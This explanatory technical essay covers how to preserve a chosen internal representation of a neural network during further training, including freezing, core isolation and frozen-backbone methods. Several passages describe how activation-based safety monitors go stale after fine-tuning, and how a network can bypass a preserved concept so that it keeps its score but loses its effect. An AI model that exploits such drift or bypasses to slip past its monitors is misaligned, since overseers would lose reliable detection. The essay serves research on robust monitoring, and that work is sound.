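# Protecting one internal representation while a neural network keeps learning

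## What it means to keep one representation fixed

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs are close to the ones its developers want. The network turns an input into an output by computing further lists of numbers, called activations. Some of these track concepts, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Researchers call the activations that track a concept a representation of it.

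A network usually keeps changing after someone finds a useful representation in it. Developers fine-tune it on new data, adapt it for particular customers and train it on harder tasks, and each round changes the weights. Anyone who relies on that representation needs a way to preserve it while the rest of the network keeps learning.

One reason to keep a representation fixed is monitoring. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained small classifiers on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to catch users seeking help with cyberattacks. The model computes those activations anyway, so the classifiers cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a second language model as a monitor. Google has put such classifiers into the public versions of Gemini. Another reason is that a representation can define a goal. Prasad, Watts and colleagues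 (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a model's internal estimate of whether a claim had been properly corrected as the reward in further training. There are also proposals to define an agent's whole goal by a concept inside its own network. In all these cases, someone has chosen an activation, a direction or a group of units that ought to stay fixed, which we call the designated representation.

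### Weights, activations and readouts

A layer of a network multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of weights W to give a new list of numbers, called activations, h = Wx. Real layers usually then apply a non-linear function to the result. A list of a thousand activations is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a concept tends to correspond to a direction in that space more than to any single entry in the list. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) calls this idea by its usual name, the linear representation hypothesis. Most work on the subject assumes it, though it has exceptions.

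In *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026) write the hypothesis as a sum. The activation for an input x is f₁(x)φ₁ + f₂(x)φ₂ + …, where each f measures how strongly a pattern is present in the input, and each φ is the vector along which the layer encodes that pattern. Networks often encode more patterns than they have units, so these vectors overlap and partly interfere.

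To get the number f back out, one multiplies the activation by a second list of weights r, called a readout, and sums the products. If r suits the encoding, the sum is close to f. This sum is the concept score. A readout that researchers fit from outside the network is called a probe. The simplest probe that Kramár and colleagues tried computes this sum for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a prompt and averages the results. The network also has readouts of its own, since each later layer must extract what it needs from the layers before it.

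A representation and its readout are separate, so the representation can change even if a developer stores the readout in a file and never edits it. The readout may then no longer match the representation.

The process that changes a representation during further training also causes catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. McCaffary (2021), in *Towards Continual Task Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, traces the finding to papers from 1989 and 1990. In the earlier paper, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on 17 sums involving the number one until it got them all right, then began training it on sums with two. After a single round of the new sums, it could no longer do the old ones. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, explain more generally that an update that improves the current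 task may disturb the internal representations or decision boundaries that earlier tasks depend on.

Much of what is called forgetting may be a mismatch between a network's changed representation and its old readouts. In *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on ten tasks in sequence and, after each one, fitted new readouts for all the tasks. The original readouts got steadily worse at the tasks they had been trained on, but the new ones lost far less accuracy. This suggests that only a small part of the information was lost, and the rest was still in the network in a form that the original readouts no longer matched.

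### A network with two hidden units

A network small enough to check by hand shows how this happens. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, as input and computes two hidden values, h = Wx. W starts as the 2 by 2 identity matrix, so at first h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. The output is h₁ + h₂. The designated representation is the first hidden unit, and the concept score is its value, h₁.

The concept score matters particularly on one input, p = (1, 0), where it is 1. For a new task, the developers want the network to output 3 on the input q = (1, 1), where it currently outputs 2. The concept score on q is also 1.

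Take one step of gradient descent, the standard training rule, with half the squared error as the loss and a rate of 0.25. The error on q is 2 − 3 = −1. The gradient for each entry of W is the error, times the output weight of the hidden unit concerned, times the input that the entry multiplies. The last two are 1 in every case, so all four gradients are −1, and the step adds 0.25 to every entry:

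W = [1.25, 0.25; 0.25, 1.25]

On q, both hidden values are now 1.5 and the output is 3, so the network has learned the new task in one step, with no error. But the score on p has risen from 1 to 1.25, and the score on q from 1 to 1.5, even though the readout has not changed and still takes only the first hidden value.

In Masip and colleagues' terms, the direction that encodes the concept has rotated and stretched. It was (1, 0) and is now (1.25, 0.25), about 11 degrees away and 27 percent longer. They call the result readout misalignment. The information is undamaged, because a new readout with weights 5/6 and −1/6 gives exactly 1 on both p and q again.

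The same thing happens to monitors on real language models. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes to detect four safety-related concepts in two open models, froze the probes, updated the models in twelve routine ways and tested the probes again. Duan measured AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and counted a fall of 0.05 or more as a large drop. Reducing the precision of the weights caused large drops in about 2 percent of cases. Fine-tuning caused them in 43 to 54 percent of cases, even with light methods that train only a small addition to the model. Probes for personal information degraded most and probes for refusal least. Fresh probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost accuracy, so the models still mostly represented the concepts.

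Probes lose more accuracy with longer training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that the accuracy of probes fitted to a model in the middle of training fell almost to chance within 1,500 further steps. A linear map with a shift, fitted on pairs of old and new activations, restored the probes in all nine cases tested, while a pure rotation corrected only about half of the drift.

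For monitors, it is often enough to let the representation change and refit the readout now and then. Duan repaired every stale probe in a test set of 111 with a map that needed no labelled examples. But the repair needs either activations from the old model or new labels to determine the right score. Somebody also has to notice that the probe is stale, and its scores still look normal. Where the score defines a goal, whoever refits the readout is in effect choosing the goal again.

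Prasad and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the original model and computed the reward from its activations. When they ran the same reward probes on the trained model, the success rates hardly changed. This is a counterexample to the idea that readouts always go stale, though the comparison used one random seed and was made after 360 training steps.

### Four things "fixed" can mean

A request to keep a concept fixed can refer to the weights that compute it, to its score on chosen inputs, to its score on all inputs, or to its effect on what the network does. People slide between these easily. The two-unit network pulls them apart:

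| Change to the network | Score on p | Score on q | Output on p | Output on q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One unprotected step | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| W frozen; a new earlier layer doubles x₁ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| First row of W becomes (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Second row of W becomes (−1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Freezing the weights is the most obvious protection and the easiest to verify, but it may not be enough if another layer before W keeps training. If that layer learns to double the first input, q reaches W as (2, 1) and the output is 3, so the network has learned the new task without changing W. However, the score on p is now 2. This is called input drift, in which the frozen part still computes the same function but receives different inputs.

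Something similar happened in GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI language model. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) located weight vectors that push the model towards abusive words whenever they are active. They then trained it on pairs of continuations to prefer the inoffensive one. Its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse. Yet every block of weights, including the toxic vectors, still pointed in almost exactly the same direction as before (cosine similarity above 0.99). Tiny changes across many layers had shifted the activations reaching the toxic vectors, so these vectors became active less often. The researchers wanted this outcome, but if they had hoped to preserve a concept, keeping the weights nearly unchanged would not have protected it either.

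Perhaps one should hold the score fixed rather than the weights. This is feasible on chosen inputs, but it leaves a great deal unconstrained. Any first row of the form (1, c) gives a score of exactly 1 on p, but with c = 0.5 the score on q is 1.5, as wrong as after the unprotected step. The set of inputs on which a method enforces its constraint is its coverage, and here the coverage is a single point. Masip and colleagues show that in their simple model a concept's encoding receives no push from a task in which the concept never occurs. Coverage matters even in this most favorable case, because a training step on the input (0, 1) leaves the score on p at 1 but changes it on q, where the two inputs occur together.

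Choosing the inputs well is also hard. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, which are common in real use, even when the model stayed the same. A list of test prompts that looks thorough may cover little of what users send.

Holding the concept score fixed on every possible input does not guarantee that the concept keeps its effect on the output. In the two-unit network, the score stays fixed if the first row of W is frozen and no layer is allowed in front of it. Suppose further training then teaches the network to ignore the first input and output x₂ alone. If the output weights are also fixed, the only solution is for the second row to become (−1, 1), which makes the second hidden unit subtract whatever the first one adds. The concept score is unchanged on every input, but the output on p falls from 1 to 0.

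This is a bypass, a change in behaviour that leaves the designated representation intact but stops it from having its former effect. An inspector could easily miss it, because raising h₁ directly would still raise the output by the same amount. The old path from the concept to the output still works, but a second path cancels it whenever the concept comes from the input. If the output weights can train too, training can produce the same result more simply by setting the weight on h₁ to zero.

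Even before further training, a concept that can be read from a network's activations may have only a weak connection to its behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, many of which match recognisable concepts, to examine a probe for truthfulness. The directions closest to the probe were often not the ones the model used. Removing directions chosen by taking into account how active they were flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6 percent of cases, nearly three times the rate for the directions closest to the probe.

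*Representation Without Control* (2026) reports a similar gap in Google's Gemma. A readout could distinguish gains and losses in a gambling story that were realised from those that existed only on paper, and it worked on prompts unlike those used to build it. Pushing the activation along the readout's direction did not reliably change how much risk the model took. The paper acknowledges that the result may be specific to Gemma or to numerical answers. Neither study involved further training. But if a representation has little influence on behaviour now, even keeping it perfectly fixed during further training will do little to preserve that behaviour.

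How much a representation's effect on the output matters depends on what the representation is used for. A monitor doesn't need to affect the output, provided its score still correlates with the behavior it is meant to flag. But a goal concept that no longer affects the output has failed completely, even if its score is well preserved.

### Retention and acquisition

Evaluating any attempt at protection requires measuring both retention, which is how well the old ability or representation survives further training, and acquisition, which is how well the network learns the new task. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defines the corresponding failures for classifiers as forgetting and intransigence. Forgetting is the network's best past accuracy on an old task minus its current accuracy. If accuracy on the first task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6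 and then 0.5 as the network learns later tasks, forgetting is 0.8 minus 0.5, or 0.3. Intransigence is the accuracy on the new task of a reference model trained on all the data at once, minus the accuracy on that task of the network trained in sequence.

Retention alone can't show whether a method works, because a network that has stopped learning also retains what it had. With the learning rate set to zero, the two-unit network's score on p stays at 1 and its output on q stays at 2. The unprotected step raises the output on q to 3, but it also moves the score on p to 1.25. A useful method must bring the output on q close to 3 while keeping the score on p close to 1. The score on q shows how far the protection extends beyond the input it was designed for.

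In practice, networks that retain more usually learn less. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared two ways of fine-tuning a language model. Supervised training on worked examples taught the model the new task faster but disrupted more of its existing internal circuits. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own attempts, preserved more of those circuits but sometimes fell short on the new task. When a paper reports excellent retention, readers should therefore check how much the network learned.

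Averages can also hide losses. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued the training of six language models on recent web pages and compared their answers question by question. On true-or-false questions about events from before its original cutoff date, OLMo2-7B improved by 16.7 percentage points, with 26.0 percent of its answers going from wrong to right and 9.3 percent from right to wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B the corresponding figures were 8.2 and 8.5 percent, so its accuracy hardly moved even though about one answer in six changed. The net figure may be what matters for general knowledge, but someone who depends on one particular concept has to measure that concept, since it could be among the losses even when the average is good.

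Good retention after one kind of training does not guarantee good retention after another. *Mind the Domain Gap* (2026) taught language models mathematics by different methods, trained them further on other material and measured what share of its starting accuracy each model kept. The method that kept the largest share after one kind of further training did not necessarily do so after another.

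## Freezing neurons and cutting the connections into them

The most direct way to protect a hidden unit is to stop training its weights. In the two-unit network, that means holding the first row of W at (1, 0) while the second row learns. At the same learning rate as before, each step now removes half of the remaining error on q instead of all of it, so training takes only a few more steps. The second row settles at (0.5, 1.5). The hidden values on q are then 1 and 2, so the output is 3, as the developers wanted, and the concept score still equals x₁ on every input. However, the output on p rises from 1 to 1.5, just as it did without protection, because freezing a unit preserves only that unit and the rest of the old behaviour can still change.

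A trainable layer beneath W would bring back input drift, and even a small drift can change what a monitor flags. If that layer learns to multiply the first input by 1.1, the score on p becomes 1.1, and a monitor with a threshold of 1.05 would flag p. Ten such layers stacked together would raise the score to about 2.6.

Gurbuz and Dovrolis (2022) explain in *NISPA* that training alters a unit directly, through the weights on its incoming connections, and indirectly, through the weights of every unit on a path from the input to it. Freezing the unit prevents only the direct change.

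### Sealing off a frozen core

To block the indirect route as well, developers can freeze the units that the protected unit depends on and cut the connections from all the others. In the example, the lower layer has two units, u₁ and u₂, which pass on x₁ and x₂. The concept unit takes u₁ with weight 1 and u₂ with weight 0. The developers freeze u₁ and keep the weight from u₂ fixed at 0. Everything else can then train, and the score stays equal to x₁ on every input. The second hidden unit can still take u₁ as an input, as it does with the row (0.5, 1.5), so new learning can reuse the frozen feature.

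In this example, the cut has no immediate effect because the weight was already zero. Cutting a nonzero weight introduces a measurable error right away, in exchange for avoiding an unknown amount of drift later. If the concept unit had started with weights (1, 0.2), cutting the connection from u₂ would have immediately lowered the score on q from 1.2 to 1.

In *Continual Learning via Neural Pruning*, Golkar, Kagan and Cho (2019) trained a network on one task, found the neurons whose average activation exceeded a threshold, and set to zero all the weights running from the inactive neurons to the active ones, which they called interference weights. The weights into inactive neurons could then change in any way without altering the old output. To leave enough inactive neurons for later tasks, they pruned each network until its accuracy had fallen by a margin chosen in advance, usually between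 0.05 and 2 percent, and called this graceful forgetting. Gurbuz and Dovrolis made similar cuts repeatedly during training, and each time added an equal number of new connections that did not lead into the protected units.

### How DEFT picks the core

*Hilbert Operator for Progressive Encoding (HOPE)* (Mobahi and Bartlett, 2026) presents a recent version called Dispersed Elastic Fine-Tuning (DEFT). DEFT builds on a general method for measuring how much each neuron contributes to a trained network. HOPE calls this contribution the neuron's capacity and defines it as the length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector multiplied by the root mean square of its activation. A neuron therefore has high capacity if it is often strongly active and its outgoing weights are large. On the inputs p and q, the first hidden unit of the small network has activations 1 and 1, and a capacity of 1. The second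 has activations 0 and 1, and a capacity of about 0.71.

DEFT first works out the order in which the network could shrink with the least damage. At each step it finds the least damaging change, which is either removing a neuron or merging two near-duplicates into one. It scores the damage from removing a neuron with capacity c from a layer of N neurons as Nc/(E − c), where E is the layer's total capacity. Neurons that score above a chosen percentile become the core, and the rest become slack, including the spare neurons freed by merging. DEFT then sets every weight from a slack neuron to a core neuron to zero, keeps the weights from core to slack, and trains on the new task without updating the core.

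Mobahi and Bartlett prove that the core then does not drift at all. The proof goes layer by layer. Training does not change the network's input. If the core neurons in one layer still compute their old function, those in the next layer receive only old signals through frozen weights, so they also compute their old function. The only error is the one-time error from the cuts, which is at most the number of slack neurons in a layer times the capacity threshold. That limit may be large in a layer with hundreds of slack neurons, but it does not grow with further training.

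Mobahi and Bartlett tested DEFT on VGG-8, an eight-layer image classifier. They trained it on 20 classes of small photographs from the CIFAR-100 collection, then taught it to recognise house numbers from street photographs, a dataset called SVHN. They averaged the results over 20 such transfers:

| Method | Accuracy on house numbers (%) | Accuracy kept on photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Train everything | 94.1 | 7.5 |
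| Penalise changes to important weights (EWC) | 93.9 | 6.7 |
| Train only a new final layer | 36.1 | 63.1 |
| DEFT | 89.8 | 52.1 |

Guessing among 20 classes would give 5 percent, so ordinary training erased nearly everything. The network with only a new final layer scored about 63 percent, which is roughly what the original could do. DEFT scored 11 points lower. The core cannot drift, so most of that gap probably comes from the cuts and mergers, and from the old final layer losing the slack neurons it relied on.

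The test also depended on how batch normalisation was handled, which matters in deployment. This step in VGG-8 rescales each activation using running averages of recent data. Before measuring retention, Mobahi and Bartlett restored the averages from the original training. If the averages had been left to update, they would have shifted the core even if no weight changed. For example, if such a step divided the concept score by its typical size, and new data doubled that size, the score on p would fall from 1 to 0.5.

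A larger difficulty for protecting a particular concept is that DEFT chooses its core by how much each neuron contributes. On p and q, it would pick the concept unit of the small network. On p and (0, 2), the capacities would be 0.71 and 1.41, so it would freeze the other unit. An important concept that is rarely active, such as a sign that a user is planning an attack, could easily end up in the slack. The developers would have to put it in the core by hand, along with the earlier neurons that feed it.

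### Testing the cuts separately from the choice of core

DEFT both chooses a core and isolates it, so its results alone do not show which of the two is responsible. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, separated them by running the same transfers with the cuts and without them. Aguilar also tried a different way of choosing the core, called removal-value. It applies HOPE's cost formula once to the intact layer, where DEFT follows a single sequence of removals, and it measures activations on real data. The figures are the accuracy kept on the photographs, in percent:

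| How the core was chosen | 40% frozen, cut | 40% frozen, uncut | 70% frozen, cut | 70% frozen, uncut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal-value | 18.5 | 6.7 | 57.3 | 5.6 |
| DEFT | 13.9 | 6.2 | 52.1 | 5.1 |
| At random | 5.0 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

Protecting the representation required both choosing the frozen neurons well and cutting the connections into them. Without the cuts, freezing 70 percent of the neurons preserved almost nothing, whichever neurons were frozen, because the other 30 percent changed enough to disrupt the frozen neurons' inputs. With the cuts, a randomly chosen set of frozen neurons still did little better than chance. Accuracy on the house numbers was close to 81 percent in every case, so the differences in retention did not come from learning the house numbers less well.

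Cutting the connections was also worthwhile only with a large core. Aguilar compared it with a much simpler method, training the whole network at a twentieth of the learning rate with nothing frozen. This also reached 81 percent on the house numbers and kept 32.6 percent on the photographs, well ahead of both isolated cores at 40 percent frozen. Cutting the connections became worthwhile only at 70 percent frozen, where removal-value beat DEFT by 5.2 points. When Aguilar moved a network between two more similar sets of photographs and compared the methods at equal accuracy on the new task, both beat a random core comfortably, but the gap between them was too small to be sure of.

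### Why a transformer is hard to seal

Cutting works in VGG-8 because each connected pair of neurons has its own weights, which developers can set to zero. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, pairs of the main components don't have their own weights. These components are attention heads, which move information between words, and feed-forward neurons, which process each word separately. They all add their outputs to the residual stream, the running vector from which every later layer takes its input. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes the stream at any point as the sum of the word's initial vector, a vector for its position, and the output of every earlier component. Any component can therefore influence any later one, even many layers away, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. Wang counts about 630 million possible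 connections in GPT-2 small and 130 billion in Pythia-6.9B, which has 6.9 billion weights.

Suppose the stream holds two numbers, and a frozen component adds (1, 0) to it while a trainable one adds (0.1, 0.5). The stream is now (1.1, 0.5), and a frozen neuron that takes the first number receives 1.1. The neuron has only one weight for that number, so setting that weight to zero would remove the wanted 1 along with the unwanted 0.1. To protect the neuron, developers would have to freeze every earlier component or force all the trainable ones to write only in directions to which the neuron gives zero weight. Most transformers also rescale the whole stream before each block, so even a contribution in one of those directions can slightly change what the neuron receives.

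Some parts of a trained transformer already don't use each other's output. Wang compared the directions each attention head writes to with the directions later heads read from, and found that 70 to 89 percent of pairs matched far more or far less closely than expected by chance. But this describes the weights at one moment, and further training can connect parts that were separate.

Aguilar tried DEFT's cuts on DINOv3, a vision transformer, while teaching it to recognise objects from point clouds (sets of points on an object's surface). The cuts removed connections inside the feed-forward layers but left the residual stream open. The model scored 72.8 percent on images before this training. Afterwards it scored 4.4 percent with the cuts and 3.0 percent without them, both hardly better than the 2.5 percent it scored after training everything.

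In Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, Aguilar measured how much each part of the network contributed to drift in the inputs to a frozen core. Attention accounted for about 49 percent of the drift and the trainable feed-forward neurons for 27 percent. The other 24 percent came from the frozen neurons themselves. Their weights had not changed, but their inputs had, so they passed altered signals to frozen neurons in later layers.

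### Holding still the weights that would do most damage

Since the paths stay open, Aguilar's method for transformers is meant to limit the disturbance that travels along them. It freezes all the attention weights, then the feed-forward weights whose changes would disturb later layers most. It chooses the latter by a score called drift-value. In a layer y = Wx, changing the weight in row i and column j by a small amount δ changes output i by δxⱼ. If all weights receive updates of similar size and independent sign, the expected squared disturbance is proportional to the average of xⱼ². Drift-value is this average multiplied by the square of how strongly output i affects what comes next. It does not depend on the weight's current size. Aguilar's full policy, called Guarded Freezing, uses removal-value where the paths into the core can be cut and drift-value where they cannot.

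The main test taught Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts, such as the founder of a fictional organisation, each in four wordings. Acquisition was the share of facts for which the model ranked the right answer above nine wrong ones. Retention was its lowest accuracy on three standard multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 0.25. Aguilar set the learning rate high enough to do real damage and ran every method nine times. The last six methods in this table freeze attention plus about 35 percent of the feed-forward weights:

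| Method | Retention | Acquisition |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.577 | – |
| Train everything | 0.263 | 0.988 |
| Freeze attention only | 0.356 | 0.990 |
| Random weights | 0.426 | 0.994 |
| RIA score | 0.429 | 0.990 |
| Wanda score | 0.458 | 0.987 |
| SSU (whole input columns) | 0.487 | 0.988 |
| Drift-value | 0.502 | 0.990 |
| Fisher | 0.511 | 0.989 |

RIA and Wanda are scores for deciding which weights a network can do without, and Aguilar reused them to choose which weights to freeze. SSU freezes all the weights attached to an input feature at once. Fisher ranks weights by the average squared gradient of the model's loss, an estimate of the Fisher information. Training all the weights reduced the model's accuracy almost to chance. Drift-value prevented about three quarters of that drop while the model learned just as many facts. It did slightly worse than Fisher, but by less than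 the threshold Aguilar had set for a meaningful difference, on this model and five others. Its practical advantage is that it needs only one forward pass and no gradients.

On DINOv3, choosing weights by drift-value rather than at random made a larger difference. With only attention frozen, image accuracy was 9.7 percent. Also freezing a random 35 percent of the feed-forward weights raised it to 18.7 percent, and choosing that 35 percent by drift-value raised it to 44.0 percent, still far below the original 72.8 percent. Accuracy on the point clouds was near 88 percent each time.

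Drift-value retained more than LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, in some comparisons but not all. When both methods used the same number format and learned about equally well, drift-value retained 0.064 more on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.053 more on Qwen2.5-1.5B. In another run on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the formats differed and LoRA retained 0.047 more. The ordinary 16-bit format rounds away many small updates, which unintentionally freezes some weights and can inflate the measured retention of whichever method uses it. On SmolLM2-1.7B, drift-value retained more, but the model learned about 10 percentage points fewer of the facts.

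All these rankings describe the model before training, so they may go out of date. Aguilar recomputed them after 40 passes through the facts. Of all the weights in either the old or new selection, about 75 percent were in both for drift-value, and between 47 and 55 percent for Fisher. This change mattered on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the two methods were level after 40 passes but drift-value was ahead by 0.043 after 160. Recomputing Fisher every 20 passes closed the gap. The three other settings that Aguilar trained for 160 passes showed no clear difference.

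Recomputing also means releasing some frozen weights and freezing others. That is reasonable when the goal is to preserve general ability, but awkward when the goal is to keep one representation fixed. The better ranking did not stop the losses either. With drift-value, retention on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 0.642 originally to 0.524 after 40 passes and 0.443 after 160. If training on 150 facts can weaken the protection this much, it is unlikely to survive training that makes a model much more capable.

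Drift-value is also a poor guide to which weights to freeze to protect a particular concept. Calibrated on p alone, it would freeze the first column of W in the two-unit network, because x₂ is zero on p. Training on q would then give the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 1.5). The output on p would stay at 1, so performance on the old task is fully preserved, but the concept score on q would rise to 1.5. Aguilar's controls suggest a similar problem at scale. Computing the scores on random tokens instead of real text made no clear difference to retention, so the ranking seems to pick out weights that matter for almost any input. None of these experiments tracked the score of a named concept.

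### What an isolated core cannot learn

Full isolation, where it is possible, protects the core on every input and does not wear off, but it also prevents the core from improving. Suppose a blurred photograph clearly shows the concept, but the early layers produce only x₁ = 0.6. A concept unit connected to a trainable early layer could come to score 1 if that layer learns to sharpen such images, while an isolated unit will keep scoring 0.6.

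Researchers call improvement of this kind backward transfer. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) measures it as the average change in performance on each old task from when the network finished learning it to the end of all training. The paper argues that a value near zero typically means a method has isolated its tasks instead of combining what the network learns from them. For a fully isolated core, the value can't rise above zero, so real gains can be lost. In *Separating the what and how of compositional computation* (2025), a network's error on an old task kept falling after it had moved on to a related one. The same experiments with an earlier method, OWP, showed no such improvement. *Beyond Not-Forgetting* (2022) objects that freezing treats every update for a new task as interference, and shows that changing the old model can improve it when the old and new tasks push the weights in sufficiently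 similar directions.

Whether this is desirable depends on why someone is protecting the concept. Someone using it for monitoring would probably welcome a better detector and could test it on labelled examples. If the concept defines a goal, there may be no outside standard for judging whether a change improves or corrupts it, so keeping an outdated definition could be safer.

But a stale core may lose its influence. The trainable neurons can learn a sharper version of the same concept, and training will tend to strengthen whichever version gives better outputs. The trainable neurons can also cancel the old version using the connections DEFT keeps from frozen neurons to trainable ones, as in the bypass in the two-unit network. Mobahi and Bartlett's proof would still hold, because it covers only what the core computes, not how the rest of the network uses it.

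## Freezing a whole pretrained model and training new parts around it

Isolating a core is much simpler when the core is an entire model. If nothing trainable feeds into the model, input drift cannot occur and there are no connections to sever. The designated representation is then everything the model outputs, and any new ability has to come from parts that developers add.

In the two-unit network, this means freezing all of W and adding a second output with its own two weights, one on h₁ and one on h₂. Both weights start at 1, and training on q raises them to 1.5, so the new output on q is 3. The original output is still 1 on p and 2 on q, and the concept score still equals x₁ on every input. However, the new output on p is 1.5, so someone has to know which output to use.

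### Progressive networks

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, used this approach for agents that learn one video game after another. Each game gets its own network, called a column. After training the first column, they froze it and added a second with random weights. Each layer of the second column takes input from the layer below it and, through lateral connections, from the same level of the first column:

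h⁽²⁾ᵢ = f(Wᵢh⁽²⁾ᵢ₋₁ + Uᵢh⁽¹⁾ᵢ₋₁)

Here W holds the new column's own weights, U holds the lateral ones, and f sets negative values to zero. Training changes only W and U. The lateral connections run only from the first column to the new one, so the first column computes exactly what it did before, and the agent plays the first game just as well.

They measured acquisition by the average score during training, as a percentage of the score of a network trained only on the new game. These are the means for three groups of games:

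| Method | Altered versions of Pong | Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain only the output layer | 35 | 41 | 88 |
| Retrain the whole old network | 181 | 133 | 235 |
| Two columns, first one random and frozen | 134 | 96 | 185 |
| Two columns, first one pretrained and frozen | 209 | 132 | 491 |

A few mazes inflate the last column of the table, where the medians are 112 for full retraining and 115 for the pretrained pair. Still, the progressive network learned about as well as full retraining or better, and forgot nothing. Training only a new output layer on the frozen network did worse than starting from scratch. The progressive network did better because its second column also receives the raw image, so it can learn visual features that the first column lacks.

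The direction of transfer mattered too. When the agent went from ordinary Pong to a version with visual noise, the new column had to relearn some low-level vision because the old filters were not robust to noise. In the other direction, the new column could reuse all the old vision. Across the Atari games, results were worst when the new column relied entirely on the old visual layers and best when it added its own features to them.

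Every new column connects to all the earlier ones, so the number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks. Ten tasks need 45 sets of lateral connections per layer. Rusu and colleagues found that later columns used less and less of their capacity, which suggests that pruning could slow this growth. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) adapts this design to robot arms and shrinks each lateral connection from d² weights to 2rd, where d is the width of the layer and r is a small number. For a layer of 256 units and r = 8, that is 4,096 weights instead of 65,536. The number of connections still grows with the square of the number of tasks.

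### Locked-image tuning

Most later systems keep a single frozen model and build on top of it. *LiT* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) does this with a model that matches pictures to text. An image encoder and a text encoder each turn their input into a list of numbers. Training pulls the lists for a picture and its own caption together and pushes mismatched ones apart. The model can then classify a photograph by finding the class name whose list is closest to the photograph's, without having trained on labelled examples of the classes.

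One experiment compared three ways of training a model on 4 billion captioned images. With a good pretrained image encoder locked, the model classified 70.1 percent of photographs correctly on ImageNet, a standard test. Accuracy was 57.2 percent when that encoder could keep training, and 50.6 percent when the encoder started from random weights.

Freezing the encoder improved the new ability as well as preserving the old one, even though an unlocked encoder can do everything a locked one can. The unlocked encoder fit the captioned training images better, but it did worse on other datasets, and its image features became less general. Web captions are noisy, and the encoder had adapted to them at the expense of what it had learned from cleaner data.

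This worked only because the encoder's original training was broad. In a smaller experiment, Zhai and colleagues locked encoders that had the same design but different pretraining. Those trained on varied images reached 55 to 64 percent on ImageNet, while one trained only on Places, a large but narrow dataset, reached 28.5 percent. The advantage of locking also depended on the task. When the model had to find the right caption for a picture, or the right picture for a caption, unlocked encoders sometimes overtook locked ones after very long training.

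### World models on a frozen video encoder

A robot can also plan using the features of a frozen encoder. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a video encoder with about a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a predictor with 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. The predictor uses the features of the current camera frame and a possible movement to predict the features of the next frame. A model that predicts the consequences of actions is called a world model.

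The robot's goal is a photograph of the desired result, which the frozen encoder turns into features. The planner samples 800 possible movements, predicts the features each would lead to and measures their distance from the goal features. It then samples again near the best candidates, for ten rounds in all. The robot makes the chosen movement, takes a new picture and repeats the process.

In two laboratories that were not in the training data, the arm always reached a target position. Guided by two intermediate photographs, it picked up and moved a cup in 80 percent of trials and a box in 65 percent. Octo, a robot model that copies demonstrations, succeeded in 15 and 10 percent. When the task was only to grasp the box, the arm succeeded a quarter of the time. Assran and colleagues point out that such a world model can use only the information about a situation that its encoder represents.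 Errors in the encoder, the predictor or the search could each explain the low grasping rate.

In a follow-up from Meta called *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) kept the encoder fixed and increased the predictor on top of it from 22 million weights to 8 billion. As they used more computing power, prediction error fell along a smooth curve and planning succeeded more often. Only predictors with at least 2 billion weights kept the gripper closed after picking something up. Smaller ones often dropped the object.

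The frozen representation therefore stayed the same while the system using it grew more than 300-fold. No other kind of protection discussed so far has faced a comparable test. Enlarging the predictor improved performance predictably with the newer V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, but the researchers did not get the same result with the original V-JEPA 2, so a larger predictor could not be relied on to make up for less suitable features.

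### Blocking gradients from one source

Freezing did much worse in another kind of robot system. A vision-language-action model starts from a backbone, a vision-language model trained on images and text, and adds an action module that turns the backbone's activations into movements. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) tried freezing the backbone and training only the action module. They report 0 percent performance in experiments that included putting household items in a drawer and folding shirts. They attribute this to the backbone never having trained on robot data, which left its features without enough of the information needed for control.

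The action module starts with random weights, and when everything is trained together, its gradients seem to damage what the backbone learned in pretraining. One robot, told to put a spoon in a bin, picked up a piece of rubbish instead.

Their solution, knowledge insulation, stops the action module's gradients from reaching the backbone. The backbone instead keeps learning from general images and text, and also learns to predict the robot's movements as action tokens, which are codes that represent movements. At the same time, the action module learns to produce smooth, continuous movements from the backbone's activations.

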